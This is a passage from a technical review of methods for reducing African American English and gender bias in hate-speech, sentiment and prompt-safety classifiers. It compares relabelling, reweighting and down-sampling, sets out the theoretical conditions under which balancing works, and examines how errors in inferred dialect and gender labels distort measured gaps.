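Relabelling gave the best result on both tests, although the researchers changed only about 1% of the dataset. Keeping the hard tweets came close on false positives, at 13.7%, but hardly changed the gap between Black and white authors, because the classifier flagged fewer tweets by both groups, by about the same amount. Training on a random third of the data produced a slightly smaller gap than keeping the hard tweets did.

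The first column is especially relevant to balancing, which also works by weakening the link between group and label. AAE was less strongly linked to toxicity in the hard tweets than in the relabelled data, yet the hard tweets produced a larger racial gap. This suggests that the gap depends on which labels are wrong, as well as on how strongly dialect predicts the labels. The comparison doesn't test balancing directly, since none of the methods gave the two dialects the same mix of labels.

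### How far to trust the relabelling result

Zhou and colleagues call their experiment a proof of concept and warn against using the method in practice. Three of them checked 50 of the relabelled tweets and on average agreed with 84% of the changes. If that rate held for all 954 relabelled tweets, about 150 of the new labels would be wrong. The sample is small, so the true agreement rate could plausibly be between about 70% and 90%. The checkers had also designed the method.

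The translations are a larger concern. The researchers note that GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE in training. It also learned from the four examples they gave it to remove words that classifiers react to. In one, "I saw his ass yesterday" becomes "I saw him yesterday". That is a fair translation, but a model that learns to remove such words may also soften a real insult, and the method would then relabel an abusive tweet as harmless.

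Another objection is that the method only changed labels from toxic to harmless, and only for AAE tweets. Changing 954 toxic AAE labels at random would probably also have made the classifier flag fewer AAE tweets, but Zhou and colleagues don't report that comparison. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from lowering the proportion of AAE tweets labeled toxic, not from finding the right tweets to relabel. Kamiran and Calders's "massaging" changes labels to adjust such proportions, without assuming that an annotator made a mistake.

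The racial gap may also be less precise than it looks in the table. The researchers tested on 12,000 survey tweets, and only 374 of the 4,132 people in the survey were African American. If everyone contributed the same number of tweets, about 1,100 of them had Black authors, and the fall from 12.6% to 10.6% is a difference of about 22 tweets.

A gap of 3.7 points remained, about two thirds of the original. The method may have missed many wrong labels, since it left 88% of the toxic AAE labels unchanged. The Founta team also used search words to collect some of its tweets, and relabelling doesn't add tweets that the search missed. Part of the gap could reflect a real difference between the users' tweets, though Zhou and colleagues assumed there was none.

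### Asking members of the community

Zhou and colleagues recommend that AAE speakers or experts label the data. Such annotators would understand the dialect, but they may not agree with each other.

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked six Black annotators about 100 online texts containing the n-word, including whether each should be reported as hate speech. Agreement was very low, at 0.06 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. LGBTQIA+ annotators reached 0.15 on texts with a homophobic slur, and women reached 0.21 on texts with "bitch".

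Across the three communities, annotators' agreement on reporting was only slightly higher when they assumed the author belonged to their own group (0.18) than when they assumed the author was an outsider (0.15). The researchers conclude that belonging to a community isn't enough to produce a reliable set of correct labels.

The texts were hard to label because each contained a slur and was shown without the surrounding conversation. There were also few annotators, and they were recruited through networks of AI researchers. Black annotators would probably agree more about a tweet whose only unusual feature is AAE grammar. For reclaimed slurs, however, a developer who uses the majority label may be replacing one disputed label with another.

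### Language models as annotators

Researchers and companies now often have language models label texts instead of crowd workers. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations in early 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models labelled 20 short messages, each in an SAE and an AAE version with the same content. Eighteen models labelled the AAE versions toxic more often, by 9 percentage points on average, and all 19 labelled them angry more often, by 15 points on average.

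Because the content was the same, selection bias cannot explain the difference. However, the messages all express frustration or confrontation, so they are not typical tweets. Törnberg also made the AAE versions by applying a list of grammatical features to SAE sentences, which may not produce what AAE speakers would write. Developers have released newer models since.

Classifiers can learn dialect bias from labels produced by a language model. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had language models label seven hate-speech datasets and trained classifiers on the results. The classifiers applied labels such as "hate" or "offensive" to tweets in African American English (AAE) more often than to tweets in Standard American English, and had a higher false-positive rate on AAE.

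They also gave the language models information about dialect, as Sap and colleagues had done with human annotators. This had the opposite effect, and the models gave AAE tweets harmful labels more often than before. A developer therefore can't assume that a remedy for human annotators will work for a model. Balancing the dialects afterwards would leave these wrong labels in place, as it does with annotators' wrong labels.

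Some safety filters that screen prompts for image generators have similar problems. *Not Safe for All* (2026) finds that one filter flags harmless prompts in AAE too readily, while another misses some harmful ones. Dialect affected the image generators themselves much less.

Filters can also cause selection bias in language models' training data. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that quality and toxicity filters remove a disproportionate amount of AAE. In major datasets, AAE makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of documents. These filters leave too little AAE of any kind, unlike searches for swear words, which bring in too much offensive AAE.

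## When balancing across dialects works

Wrong labels and skewed searches limit how much balancing helps with hate-speech data. Two experiments with other data had neither problem. In the first, each tweet's label came from an emoji its writer had chosen. In the second, a language model rewrote labelled texts in several dialects. Balancing narrowed the gap between dialects in both experiments, and in the first it also made the classifier more accurate.

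### Sentiment labels from emoji

Moji's training set has a deliberately skewed mix of dialect and mood. Happy AAE tweets and sad SAE tweets make up 40% each, and sad AAE tweets and happy SAE tweets 10% each. Han and colleagues used DeepMoji, a network that other researchers had already trained on tweets, to turn each tweet into 2,304 numbers, then trained a small classifier on those numbers. Reweighting balances the four groups by giving each tweet a weight of 0.625 in the larger groups and 2.5 in the smaller ones. Down-sampling instead cuts every group to 10,000 tweets, leaving 40,000 in total.

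Reweighting cut the true-positive gap from 31.0 to 21.5 percentage points and raised accuracy from 71.6% to 74.0%. These are averages over five runs that differed by only a few tenths of a point on a test set of 8,000 tweets, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The results were about the same for a classifier with almost four times as many parameters, where reweighting cut the gap from 31.4 to 20.9 points.

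Han, Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with different training settings in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (2022). Each cell below gives accuracy, then the gap.

| Method | First experiment | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No balancing | 71.6 / 31.0 | 72.5 / 39.2 |
| Down-sampling | 71.9 / 23.2 | 75.9 / 13.1 |
| Reweighting | 74.0 / 21.5 | 76.0 / 13.8 |
| Adversarial training | 74.3 / 22.2 | 75.1 / 9.6 |
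| Nullspace projection | 68.5 / 33.8 | 73.2 / 18.0 |
| FairBatch | – | 75.0 / 9.5 |
| Penalty for unequal losses | – | 75.1 / 9.3 |

The second experiment started with a larger gap, and balancing removed about two thirds of it, compared with less than a third in the first. The benefit therefore depended heavily on how the researchers trained the classifier. In the second experiment, adversarial training, FairBatch and the penalty reached slightly smaller gaps than balancing, at slightly lower accuracy. Adversarial training also took 36 times as long as ordinary training in the first experiment, though ordinary training needed just 35 seconds.

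### Why accuracy rose

Balancing lowered accuracy on the biographies in Bios. The results probably differ because Moji's test set contains the four combinations of dialect and sentiment in equal numbers. Guessing the sentiment from the dialect alone would be right 80% of the time in the training data but only half the time in the test data, so a classifier that has learned to rely on dialect loses accuracy on the test set.

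A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let $r_1$ be the share of tweets the classifier gets right in the two common combinations (happy AAE and sad SAE), and $r_2$ the share in the two rare ones. If the gap is about the same size for both labels, then on the balanced test set

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{r_1+r_2}{2},\qquad \text{gap}=r_1-r_2$$

For the classifier without balancing, this gives $r_1=87\%$ and $r_2=56\%$. On a test set with the same skew as the training data, its accuracy would be $0.8\,r_1+0.2\,r_2$, or 81%. The last column below shows the same calculation for the other classifiers in the first experiment. None of the estimates come from the paper.

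| Training data | Common combinations right (%) | Rare combinations right (%) | Accuracy, balanced test (%) | Estimated accuracy, skewed test (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skewed | 87 | 56 | 71.6 | 81 |
| Down-sampled | 84 | 60 | 71.9 | 79 |
| Reweighted | 85 | 63 | 74.0 | 80 |
| Reweighted past balance | 80 | 69 | 74.5 | 78 |

Reweighting raised accuracy by 2.4 points on the balanced test, but it would have lowered accuracy by about half a point on a skewed one. The effect of balancing on accuracy therefore depends partly on which tweets the developer tests on. For Moji, the balanced test seems the better guide, since the dataset's makers introduced the link between dialect and mood rather than finding it on Twitter.

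Another result supports this explanation. Han and colleagues built a version of the classifier that also takes each tweet's dialect as input. Trained on the skewed data, this version had a gap of 65.2 points and an accuracy of 64.8%. (The paper's text calls this an increase in accuracy, but its tables show a fall of almost seven points.) With reweighting, it had an accuracy of 74.9%, the highest in the experiment, and a gap of 13.8 points. The dialect input lowered accuracy when dialect predicted the label but raised it once reweighting removed that link, perhaps because the classifier could then learn how each dialect expresses a mood. The drawback is that someone has to supply the dialect of every new tweet.

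### Correcting past the point of balance

Reweighting still left a gap of 21.5 points, so Han and colleagues tried other targets, in which AAE tweets made up between 80% and 20% of the happy tweets. The best results came at 40%, which is past the 50% balance point and mildly reverses the original skew. The training weight is then 20% happy AAE, 30% happy SAE, 30% sad AAE and 20% sad SAE. With reweighting, the gap fell to 11.3 points and accuracy rose to 74.5%. With down-sampling, the gap was 11.8 points and accuracy was 71.7%.

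The second experiment supports the same conclusion. An ordinary classifier trained on the 40% mix was fairer than one trained on exactly balanced data.

It isn't clear why overcorrecting helps. DeepMoji may have already learned links between dialect and mood from its own training tweets. Both teams left DeepMoji unchanged, so balancing their 100,000 tweets could not remove those links, but a small opposite skew could offset them. If so, the right amount of overcorrection would differ between language models, and 40% would not be a general rule. Han and colleagues call the test preliminary, and they singled out the 40% target based on its test results, so those results probably overstate its benefit slightly.

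To find the right target, a developer needs a separate set of tweets with reliable labels in all four combinations. Moji has such a set, but the Davidson data does not, because it contains only roughly 100 neutral AAE tweets in total.

### Which method wins depends on the data

The main purpose of the 2022 evaluation was to find out whether rankings of methods hold up when the data changes. Han and colleagues compared eight methods on training sets that they skewed to varying degrees, while keeping the test set fixed. They mixed the original shares $P$ with balanced shares $Q$:

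$$P'(y,g)=(1-\alpha)\,P(y,g)+\alpha\,Q(y,g)$$

At $\alpha=0$ the data is unchanged, at $\alpha=1$ it is balanced, and at $\alpha=2$ the skew is reversed. If 90% of nurses are women in the original data, the share is 50% at $\alpha=1$ and 10% at $\alpha=2$.

On Moji, when happy and sad tweets were equally common, most methods performed about the same regardless of how strongly dialect predicted mood. Only the untreated classifier and nullspace projection varied much. The methods differed more when 90% of the training tweets were happy. Reweighting and one version of the loss penalty, which both compensate for rare labels as well as rare groups, then had the best accuracy and the best overall trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Down-sampling was about equally fair to the dialects across these mixes, but less accurate than those two methods.

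The researchers also removed the link between dialect and mood and varied only the share of happy tweets. All the methods, including ordinary training, then had gaps of roughly 10 to 18 points. Uneven labels alone therefore did little to widen the gap, but removing the link did not eliminate it.

The methods ranked differently on Bios. Adversarial training did best when the researchers varied only the gender mix within professions, because it doesn't use the profession labels and so isn't affected by there being 28 of them. Down-sampling lost the most accuracy, since it left few biographies to learn from. FairBatch stopped with an error when a batch contained no texts from the smallest cell.

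Reweighting by the author's gender hardly changed anything on a third dataset, 2,883 Facebook posts that annotators had rated for mood from 1 to 9. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings rose from 0.634 to 0.637, and the difference between men and women grew by half a point. Nullspace projection raised the correlation to 0.705 and reduced the difference, perhaps because such a simple method suits a small dataset.

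In hate-speech data, as in the Moji tests with 90% happy tweets, one label dominates and dialect predicts it. That would favour reweighting over down-sampling, provided the labels are as reliable as Moji's.

### Safety prompts in six varieties of English

*Not Safe for All* tests balancing on a filter for image-generator prompts. The researchers collected 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in SAE and had GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, rewrite each in five other varieties: AAE, Chicano, Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican English. Each rewrite kept the original's label. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, to separate harmful from harmless prompts.

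All six versions of a prompt went into the same set, either training or test, so the filter could not do well on a test prompt by memorizing its version in another dialect. The training set stayed at about 4,150 prompts, and only the share of SAE changed. The table shows averages over ten runs. "Worst group" means the combination of dialect and label on which the filter did worst, and the gap is the average difference in false-positive rate between SAE and the other varieties. The prompt counts are estimates from the size of the dataset.

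| Share of SAE in training | Prompts in other varieties | Worst-group accuracy (%) | False-positive gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 | 68.2 | 11.5 |
| 99.5% | 21 | 84.6 | 5.2 |
| 99% | 42 | 99.5 | 0.1 |
| 97.5% | 104 | 99.1 | 0.2 |
| One sixth (balanced) | 3,460 | 99.95 | 0.0 |

The filter trained only on SAE recognised harmful prompts equally well in every variety, but it flagged too many harmless ones in the other five. Training on balanced data removed this problem. A single mistake in one of the ten runs would produce a worst-group accuracy of 99.95%.

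The gap arose because the filter had not been trained on the other dialects and tended to treat unfamiliar wording as a sign of harm. Unlike in Moji, dialect did not predict the label, because harmful and harmless prompts were translated into the same five dialects. Since the label mix is already the same across dialects, equal totals for each dialect are enough for this kind of problem.

Ordinary training nearly closed the gap when only 1% of the training data was in other varieties, or about eight prompts for each. The experiment is therefore better evidence for including some dialect texts than for making the groups equal in size.

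Balancing could matter more when there are even fewer dialect texts. With only 0.5% dialect texts, the researchers tried drawing equal numbers from every combination of dialect and label in each training step. The gap fell from 5.2 to 3.0 points. Adding an objective that concentrates on the worst-performing group lowered it only to 2.9, so they conclude that most of the improvement comes from equal exposure. But the gap varied by six or seven points from run to run, so ten runs are too few to be confident that the equal draws helped at all.

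It is uncertain how far these results carry over to real users, because GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect versions and no native speakers checked them. A model may use the same few markers repeatedly, and a filter would then learn much more from eight examples than from eight tweets by real people.

The task is also unusually easy, as the near-perfect accuracy shows. The researchers attribute this to a clear difference between harmful and harmless content. Differences in format may also have helped the filter tell the prompts apart. The researchers had GPT-5.4 expand photo captions into strings of keywords such as "35mm lens" for the harmless prompts, and took the harmful ones from a separate benchmark.

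Finally, the experiment used only one kind of classifier, trained on labels that dialect could not have influenced. It shows that balancing can work under these conditions, but annotated tweets seldom meet them.

### Two conditions for success

Schrouff and colleagues set out conditions under which balancing is guaranteed to work. They divide what a classifier can observe, $X$, into three parts. With $Y$ for the label and $G$ for the group, as before, the parts are:

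- $X_Y$, features connected to the label but not to the group, such as the names of operations in a surgeon's biography
- $X_G$, features connected to the group but not to the label, such as "she"
- $X_{YG}$, features connected to both, which they call entangled

They consider the weights that Kamiran and Calders used, which make label and group independent. Write $Q$ for the data after balancing. The two conditions are

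$$E_Q[Y\mid X]=E_Q[Y\mid X_Y]\qquad\text{and}\qquad X_Y\perp_Q G\mid Y$$

The first condition is that $X_Y$ is sufficient for predicting the label, meaning the rest of the text adds no information about the label once $X_Y$ is known. The second is that $X_Y$ is independent of the group among texts with the same label. For example, biographies of male and female surgeons must mention operations equally often and in the same ways.

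Together, the conditions reduce the true-positive and false-positive gaps to zero. Under the first, the best classifier for the balanced data uses only $X_Y$. Under the second, $X_Y$ has the same distribution in both groups among texts with the same true label, so the classifier labels the same share of those texts positive in each group. The classifier's accuracy also stays the same if the link between group and label later changes, as long as the labels stay equally common and nothing else changes.

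This describes an ideal classifier with unlimited data. A real one also has to separate $X_Y$ from the other features, and balancing doesn't guarantee that it will. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that this is why, in an earlier study, balancing worked only for models already trained on large datasets. However, the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so balancing may still help when they don't hold.

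### Testing the conditions on coloured digits

Schrouff and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because they could control every relationship in the data. They trained a small neural network to classify digits as below five or not. They covered the top of each image with red or blue noise, whose colour stood in for the protected attribute. In the unbalanced training data, 95% of the digits below five had red noise, compared with only 10% of the rest.

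They tested each network on images like its training data and on images in which colour was unrelated to the digit. The last three columns below show results from the second test. The worst group is the combination of digit size and colour with the lowest accuracy. The gap is the average of the true-positive and false-positive gaps, calculated from the network's scores.

| Training data | Accuracy on similar images (%) | Accuracy, colour unrelated (%) | Worst group (%) | Gap (points) |
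| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unbalanced | 93.7 | 71.7 | 38.0 | 53.9 |
| Balanced | 87.1 | 88.0 | 83.6 | 1.8 |
| Balanced, with a second confounder | 76.9 | 64.7 | 55.5 | 9.4 |
| Balanced, with entangled colour | 90.3 | 67.2 | 0.0 | 55.4 |

Balancing almost eliminated the gap in the simple case, which meets both conditions. As on Moji, accuracy rose on the test where the attribute was uninformative. When the researchers tried to recover the colour from the network's internal representation, they did no better than guessing, so the network had apparently stopped using it.

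A confounder is an outside factor that creates a misleading link with the label. For the third row, the researchers added a green cross at the top left or top right of each image. The cross was on one side for 20% of the small digits and 90% of the large ones. They balanced digit size against colour but did not balance the cross's position. The network learned to rely on the cross, and its accuracy fell by 12 points on images where the cross gave no information. Part of the colour gap also returned, because the cross was still weakly correlated with colour after balancing.

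The fourth row shows the worst failure. In the training images, the noise was blue if the digit was large or the attribute was 1, and red otherwise. Balancing made digit size and attribute independent, but every training image with red noise still showed a small digit. In the test images, the colour depended only on the attribute, so half of the large digits had red noise. The network most likely classified all of these as small, which would explain the worst-group accuracy of zero. If it was right on every small digit with red noise and on about 84% of the images with blue noise, its overall accuracy would be 67%, as in the table.

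More balancing can't fix entangled features, but adding a penalty may. When the researchers penalised the network for treating the two colours differently within each label, worst-group accuracy rose markedly in the entangled case. With the green cross, the same penalty reduced worst-group accuracy to chance, probably because the network then relied on the cross alone. A developer therefore needs some idea of why balancing failed before choosing what to add.

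Schrouff and colleagues show one way to find out, using photographs of celebrities and the task of detecting blond hair. About half of the women in the data are blond, compared with 7% of the men. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 31% to 67% and cut the gap from 24 points to 12.5. Starting from a network already trained on a large image collection helped only a little more. Applying the penalty to the unbalanced data removed the gap but reduced worst-group accuracy to 15%. They had seen the same pattern with the green cross, so they suspect that another attribute, which they had not balanced, also affects the predictions.

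### Biographies, emoji and annotated tweets

Schrouff and colleagues don't apply their conditions to dialect or hate speech, so the rest of this argument is an inference from their theory. It depends on whether the label comes before or after the text.

In Bios, the label is a person's profession, which is settled before anyone writes the biography and shapes what it contains. If men and women in a profession do similar work and their biographies describe it in similar words, both conditions roughly hold. Moji is similar, because the writer's mood leads to both the words and the emoji. The link between dialect and mood in Moji also comes from the choice of which tweets to include, and reweighting mostly reverses that choice. In the prompt experiment, the label was settled before the language model added any dialect.

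In hate-speech data, the text comes first and the annotator's label follows from it. If annotators react to dialect as well as content, the second condition fails. In the version of the 1,000-tweet example with 100 mislabelled AAE tweets, 30% of the tweets in each dialect are truly offensive. All 240 SAE tweets labelled offensive are truly offensive, but only 60 of the 160 AAE tweets labelled offensive are (37.5%).

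Kamiran and Calders's weights bring the share of data labelled offensive to 40% in both dialects. By weight, truly offensive tweets then make up 40% of the SAE data but only 15% of the AAE data (37.5% of the 40% labelled offensive). Real offence was unrelated to dialect before balancing, so balancing has created a link between them. The first condition also fails, because even a classifier that recognised real offence perfectly could use dialect to predict the labels, since 29% of the harmless AAE data is labelled offensive and none of the harmless SAE data is. Schrouff and colleagues prove that balancing can create such links whenever the features and the group both influence the label, and their test on product reviews shows that it can also reduce accuracy.

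The conditions would be easier to meet if the annotators made no mistakes and only the search was skewed. Offensive tweets would still have to contain the same kinds of offence in both dialects, and harmless tweets would also have to be alike. Even if every label were correct, a list of search terms that picks up mostly insults in one dialect and mostly casual swearing in the other would break the second condition.

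*Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media* (2020) describes a method meant to reduce racial bias in hate-speech classifiers. It reweights the training data and changes the loss function when fine-tuning BERT, using two public datasets of hateful and offensive language. The researchers used cross-domain validation, which tests a classifier on data from a different source. This is a sensible check because a classifier can do well on its own dataset by learning how its annotators labeled and which search terms were used to collect it. But reweighting without correcting the labels would not fix the problem in the example above.

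Reclaimed slurs are probably the clearest case of entangled features, because they can signal both dialect and offence. Suppose a dataset has 400 correctly labelled tweets, 100 for each combination of dialect and label. A certain slur appears in every offensive tweet and also in every harmless AAE tweet, where it isn't meant as an insult. Of the 300 tweets with the slur, 200 are offensive, so a classifier that looks only at this word gives each of them a two-thirds probability of being offensive and flags them all. It wrongly flags every harmless AAE tweet and no harmless SAE tweets, even though the data is balanced. Schrouff and colleagues work through the same arithmetic with abstract variables.

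Real tweets contain other words that help distinguish an insult from a greeting, so a classifier won't necessarily get every tweet wrong. Still, two of Davidson and colleagues' classifiers flagged nearly every tweet containing the n-word ending in "-a". To teach a classifier the difference, a developer would need many correctly labelled harmless tweets that contain the slur, so that the word alone no longer predicts the label.

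## Inferred attributes and combined groups

Developers can balance a training set only if they know which group each text belongs to. Pronouns reveal gender in biographies, but most tweet datasets record neither the race nor the gender of the author, so researchers infer them with software. The software's mistakes affect both the balancing and the test of whether it worked. Balancing race and gender separately can also leave combinations of the two very uneven.

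### How software infers dialect

The dialect model that Maronikolakis and colleagues used comes from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016). To train it without labelling tweets as AAE, the researchers took 59.2 million geolocated tweets that 2.8 million users in the United States sent in 2013. For each tweet, they looked up the percentages of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents in its census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. They then averaged these percentages over each user's tweets to get four numbers, which they call a "rough proxy" for the likely demographics of the author and the neighbourhood.

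The model has a set of word probabilities for each of the four categories and treats every word in a tweet as drawn from one category. It starts by assuming that a user's mix of categories resembles that of their neighbourhood. Training then repeatedly reassigns each word, depending on how common the word is in a category and how much of the tweet is already assigned to that category. A tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood can therefore get a low AAE score if its words are typical of white neighbourhoods.

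The African American category matched what linguists know about AAE. Thirty of the 31 spellings that earlier studies had linked to AAE pronunciation were more common in this category than in the others. The habitual "be" was 12 times as common in tweets by users with high AAE scores as in tweets by users with high white scores.

Researchers still have to choose a threshold. Blodgett and colleagues kept users with a score of at least 0.8 across all their tweets. Maronikolakis and colleagues judged single tweets and used 0.5 for dialect but 0.8 for gender. A low threshold lets in more mistakes, while a high one keeps only the most strongly marked texts. The counts vary greatly with the rule. The 2022 study found 8,099 AAE tweets in the Davidson data and 4,177 in the Founta data, compared with 4,878 and 1,265 in the 2021 count. Under the stricter rule for gender, only about 5,000 of the 25,000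 Davidson tweets were assigned a gender.

Classifiers' mistakes make up a larger share of the texts they assign to a group when that group is rare. *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness* (2024) reports an AAE classifier with a precision of 0.80, meaning that 80% of the texts it called AAE had that label. But the test set used for this measurement was half AAE, while the full test data was only 2% AAE. With the same error rates on the full data, precision would be about 8%.

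### What errors do to a measured gap

The gender software in the 2022 experiment had a precision of 78.4% for masculine tweets and 79.5% for feminine ones. So about 22% of the tweets it called masculine were by women, and about 21% of those it called feminine were by men. Let $r_m$ and $r_f$ be the true rates at which a hate-speech classifier flags men's and women's tweets. If the gender mistakes have nothing to do with flagging, the measured rates are

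$$r'_m=0.784\,r_m+0.216\,r_f,\qquad r'_f=0.205\,r_m+0.795\,r_f$$

and subtracting gives

$$r'_m-r'_f=0.579\,(r_m-r_f)$$

The measured gap is therefore 58% of the true gap. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, prove that in general the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by one minus the sum of the two error shares. This rule also holds for the true-positive gap if the error shares come from texts that truly have the label.

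On this assumption, the gender gap measured at 6.1 points before balancing in the 2022 experiment had a true size of about 10.5 points. A true gap of zero would still be measured as zero, so random errors alone can't explain why the gap disappeared. However, the precision figures come from a different set of tweets and may be too high for the Davidson data.

The assumption is also doubtful when the software infers gender from the same words that the classifier uses. Suppose a dataset has 100 tweets by men and 100 by women, half of each group's tweets contain swearing, and the classifier flags all of those and no others. The true gap between genders is zero. If the gender software treats swearing as a sign of a male author, it might mislabel 20 of the women's swearing tweets and 20 of the men's polite ones. Its precision is then 80% for both genders, but the classifier flags 70% of the tweets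 labeled male and 30% of those labeled female, a measured gap of 40 points.

In *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech*, Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by using software to infer race and gender from profile photos. For 50 English-language users, the software's labels matched those of crowd workers 90% of the time for race (white or not) and 94% for gender. The workers were also guessing from the photos, so these figures don't show how often the labels match how the users would describe themselves.

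Another precaution is to infer demographics and depression from separate texts. In *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*, Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze (2021) randomly split each user's tweets, inferring race and gender from one half and depression from the other. They also tried keeping only users with very confident demographic labels, and inferring those labels from names. The depression classifiers performed similarly with all three approaches, which is some evidence that the circularity did not drive their results.

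### Balancing on inferred labels

Errors in the two directions can cancel out in the totals. With the precision figures above, a set of 1,750 "masculine" and 1,750 "feminine" tweets would have about 1,731 by men and 1,769 by women, so demographic balance would hold almost exactly. Conditional balance is much easier to upset, because the errors have to cancel within every label.

The example of 1,000 tweets had 160 offensive and 40 neutral tweets in AAE, and 240 offensive and 560 neutral ones in SAE. Suppose software gets the dialect wrong for a random 10% of the tweets in each cell:

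| Inferred group | Truly AAE | Truly SAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAE, offensive | 144 | 24 |
| AAE, neutral | 36 | 56 |
| SAE, offensive | 16 | 216 |
| SAE, neutral | 4 | 504 |

Most of the neutral tweets labeled AAE are really SAE, because there are so many neutral SAE tweets that a tenth of them outnumber all the neutral AAE ones. Reweighting for conditional balance therefore increases the weight of the wrong tweets. Both dialects end up with an offensive rate of 40% by the inferred labels, but the rates by the true labels are 61% for AAE and 31% for SAE. Balancing has reduced the true difference from 50 points to 30, but a developer who checks it with the same software will see no difference.

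Other fairness methods may be less sensitive to errors in the protected attribute. *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* (2023) tested 14 classifiers while adding increasing numbers of random errors to that attribute. Most of the classifiers that used a fairness method kept error rates about equal across groups. The methods designed to tolerate errors in the attribute did not always do better than the others.

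Reducing bias may also be possible without the labels. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) uses people's descriptions of themselves in their profiles on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The method removes information linked to these descriptions from the classifier's features. In most settings, it reduced bias at least as well as the same kind of removal with explicit labels. However, it requires profiles, which the tweet datasets seldom include.

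### Dialect as a stand-in for race

Even perfect dialect labels would not sort authors by race. A test that uses dialect as a proxy for race groups Black authors who write in SAE with white authors, and non-Black authors who write in AAE with Black authors. Many people also switch between the two dialects, so the same author can be in both groups.

A smaller dialect gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap between Black and white authors. Suppose Black authors write 20% of their tweets in AAE and white authors write none, and a classifier flags 40% of AAE tweets and 10% of SAE tweets. It then flags 16% of Black authors' tweets and 10% of white authors'. After balancing, the classifier relies less on AAE grammar but more on names and topics that Black authors also mention in SAE. It now flags 24% of AAE tweets, 14% of Black authors' SAE tweets and still 10% of white authors' tweets.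 If both groups tweet equally often, the dialect gap has fallen from 30 points to about 12, but the classifier still flags 16% of Black authors' tweets, so the gap between Black and white authors is still 6 points.

Something similar happened when Zhou and colleagues trained on hard tweets. False positives on African American English fell by 3 points, but the gap between tweet authors of different self-reported races hardly changed.

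Grouping authors by photo and grouping them by language can give opposite results. In the photo-based data of Huang and colleagues, the n-word ending in "-a" was among the words most typical of white authors, whereas studies that infer race from language link it to Black authors. The researchers take this as a sign that inferring race from the text distorts the results. But their comparison group combined Black, Latino and Asian authors, and its typical words included "feminism" and "freebsd", so a few topics or very active users may have shaped the word list.

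### Why balancing each attribute is not enough

The following set has equal numbers of AAE and SAE tweets and equal numbers of masculine and feminine ones:

| | Masculine | Feminine | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAE | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| SAE | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Feminine AAE tweets make up only 5% of the data, so a classifier can do badly on them with little effect on its overall error. The totals would be the same with any number from 0 to 1,000 in the first cell. To balance the combinations, a developer must either give each tweet in the two small cells a weight of 5 and each tweet in the large ones a weight of 0.56, or down-sample to 100 tweets per cell, which leaves 400 tweets.

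With $k$ attributes of two values each, there are $2^k$ combined groups. If the smaller value of each attribute has a share $p$ of the $n$ texts and the attributes are unrelated, the smallest combined group has $np^k$ texts. Down-sampling every group to that size leaves

$$2^k\cdot np^k=n(2p)^k$$

With 10,000 texts and a smaller group that makes up 20% for each attribute, downsampling to equal groups leaves 4,000 texts for one attribute, 1,600 for two, 640 for three and about 100 for five. Reweighting would keep all 10,000, but with five attributes the smallest group has about three texts, each with a weight of nearly 100. Balancing the labels as well multiplies the number of cells again. According to the 2022 study's counts, the Davidson data has about 80 neutral feminine AAE tweets, so equal cells for dialect, gender and two labels would leave about 640 of its 25,000 tweets.

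Reweighting cannot help a group that has no training examples, so the developer has to find or create texts for it. Aguirre and colleagues found no Hispanic men in the training part of a depression dataset with 950 users. *Synthetic Data Generation for Intersectional Fairness by Leveraging Hierarchical Group Structure* (2024) creates examples for a small group from the larger groups that contain it. For African American women, these larger groups include all women and all African Americans.

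Having a language model write the texts is riskier. Islam (2025), in *Mitigating Intersectional Gender and Racial Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, generated about 600 reviews by prompting a model for reviews by a Black woman, and reports better results for that group. But the paper's group labels were themselves inferred from text, so the classifier may have improved mainly on stereotyped writing. The size of the gain is also unclear, because the paper gives it as both 9.5% absolute and about 9.5% relative, and both can be true only if accuracy started at 100%.

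### Whether a gain on one attribute carries over

Few researchers have tested this with balancing, so most of the evidence comes from other methods. In *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases* (2021), Subramanian, Han and colleagues used the photo-based hate-speech data, with 23,000 training tweets and four attributes: gender, age, location and race. They counted 80 groups, from broad ones such as "women" to combinations of all four attributes, and measured how far each group's true-positive rate was from the overall rate.

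One of their methods limits these differences during training, and the other is nullspace projection. The table shows the fairest versions that lost no more than about 5% of performance on the data used to choose settings.

| Method and groups it used | F1 | Average gap (points) | Worst gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No debiasing | 0.806 | 10.2 | 33.8 |
| Limits, single attributes | 0.777 | 4.8 | 23.0 |
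| Limits, all 80 groups | 0.759 | 5.9 | 13.5 |
| Projection, single attributes | 0.763 | 7.9 | 33.3 |
| Projection, all 80 groups | 0.778 | 8.6 | 45.3 |

Setting limits for single attributes halved the average gap but left one group 23 points away from the overall rate. Including combinations of attributes reduced the worst gap to 13.5 points. (The paper's text also credits this version with the lowest average gap, but in its table the single-attribute version has the lowest.) Projection with all 80 groups lowered the average gap but increased the worst one, which the average alone would not have shown.

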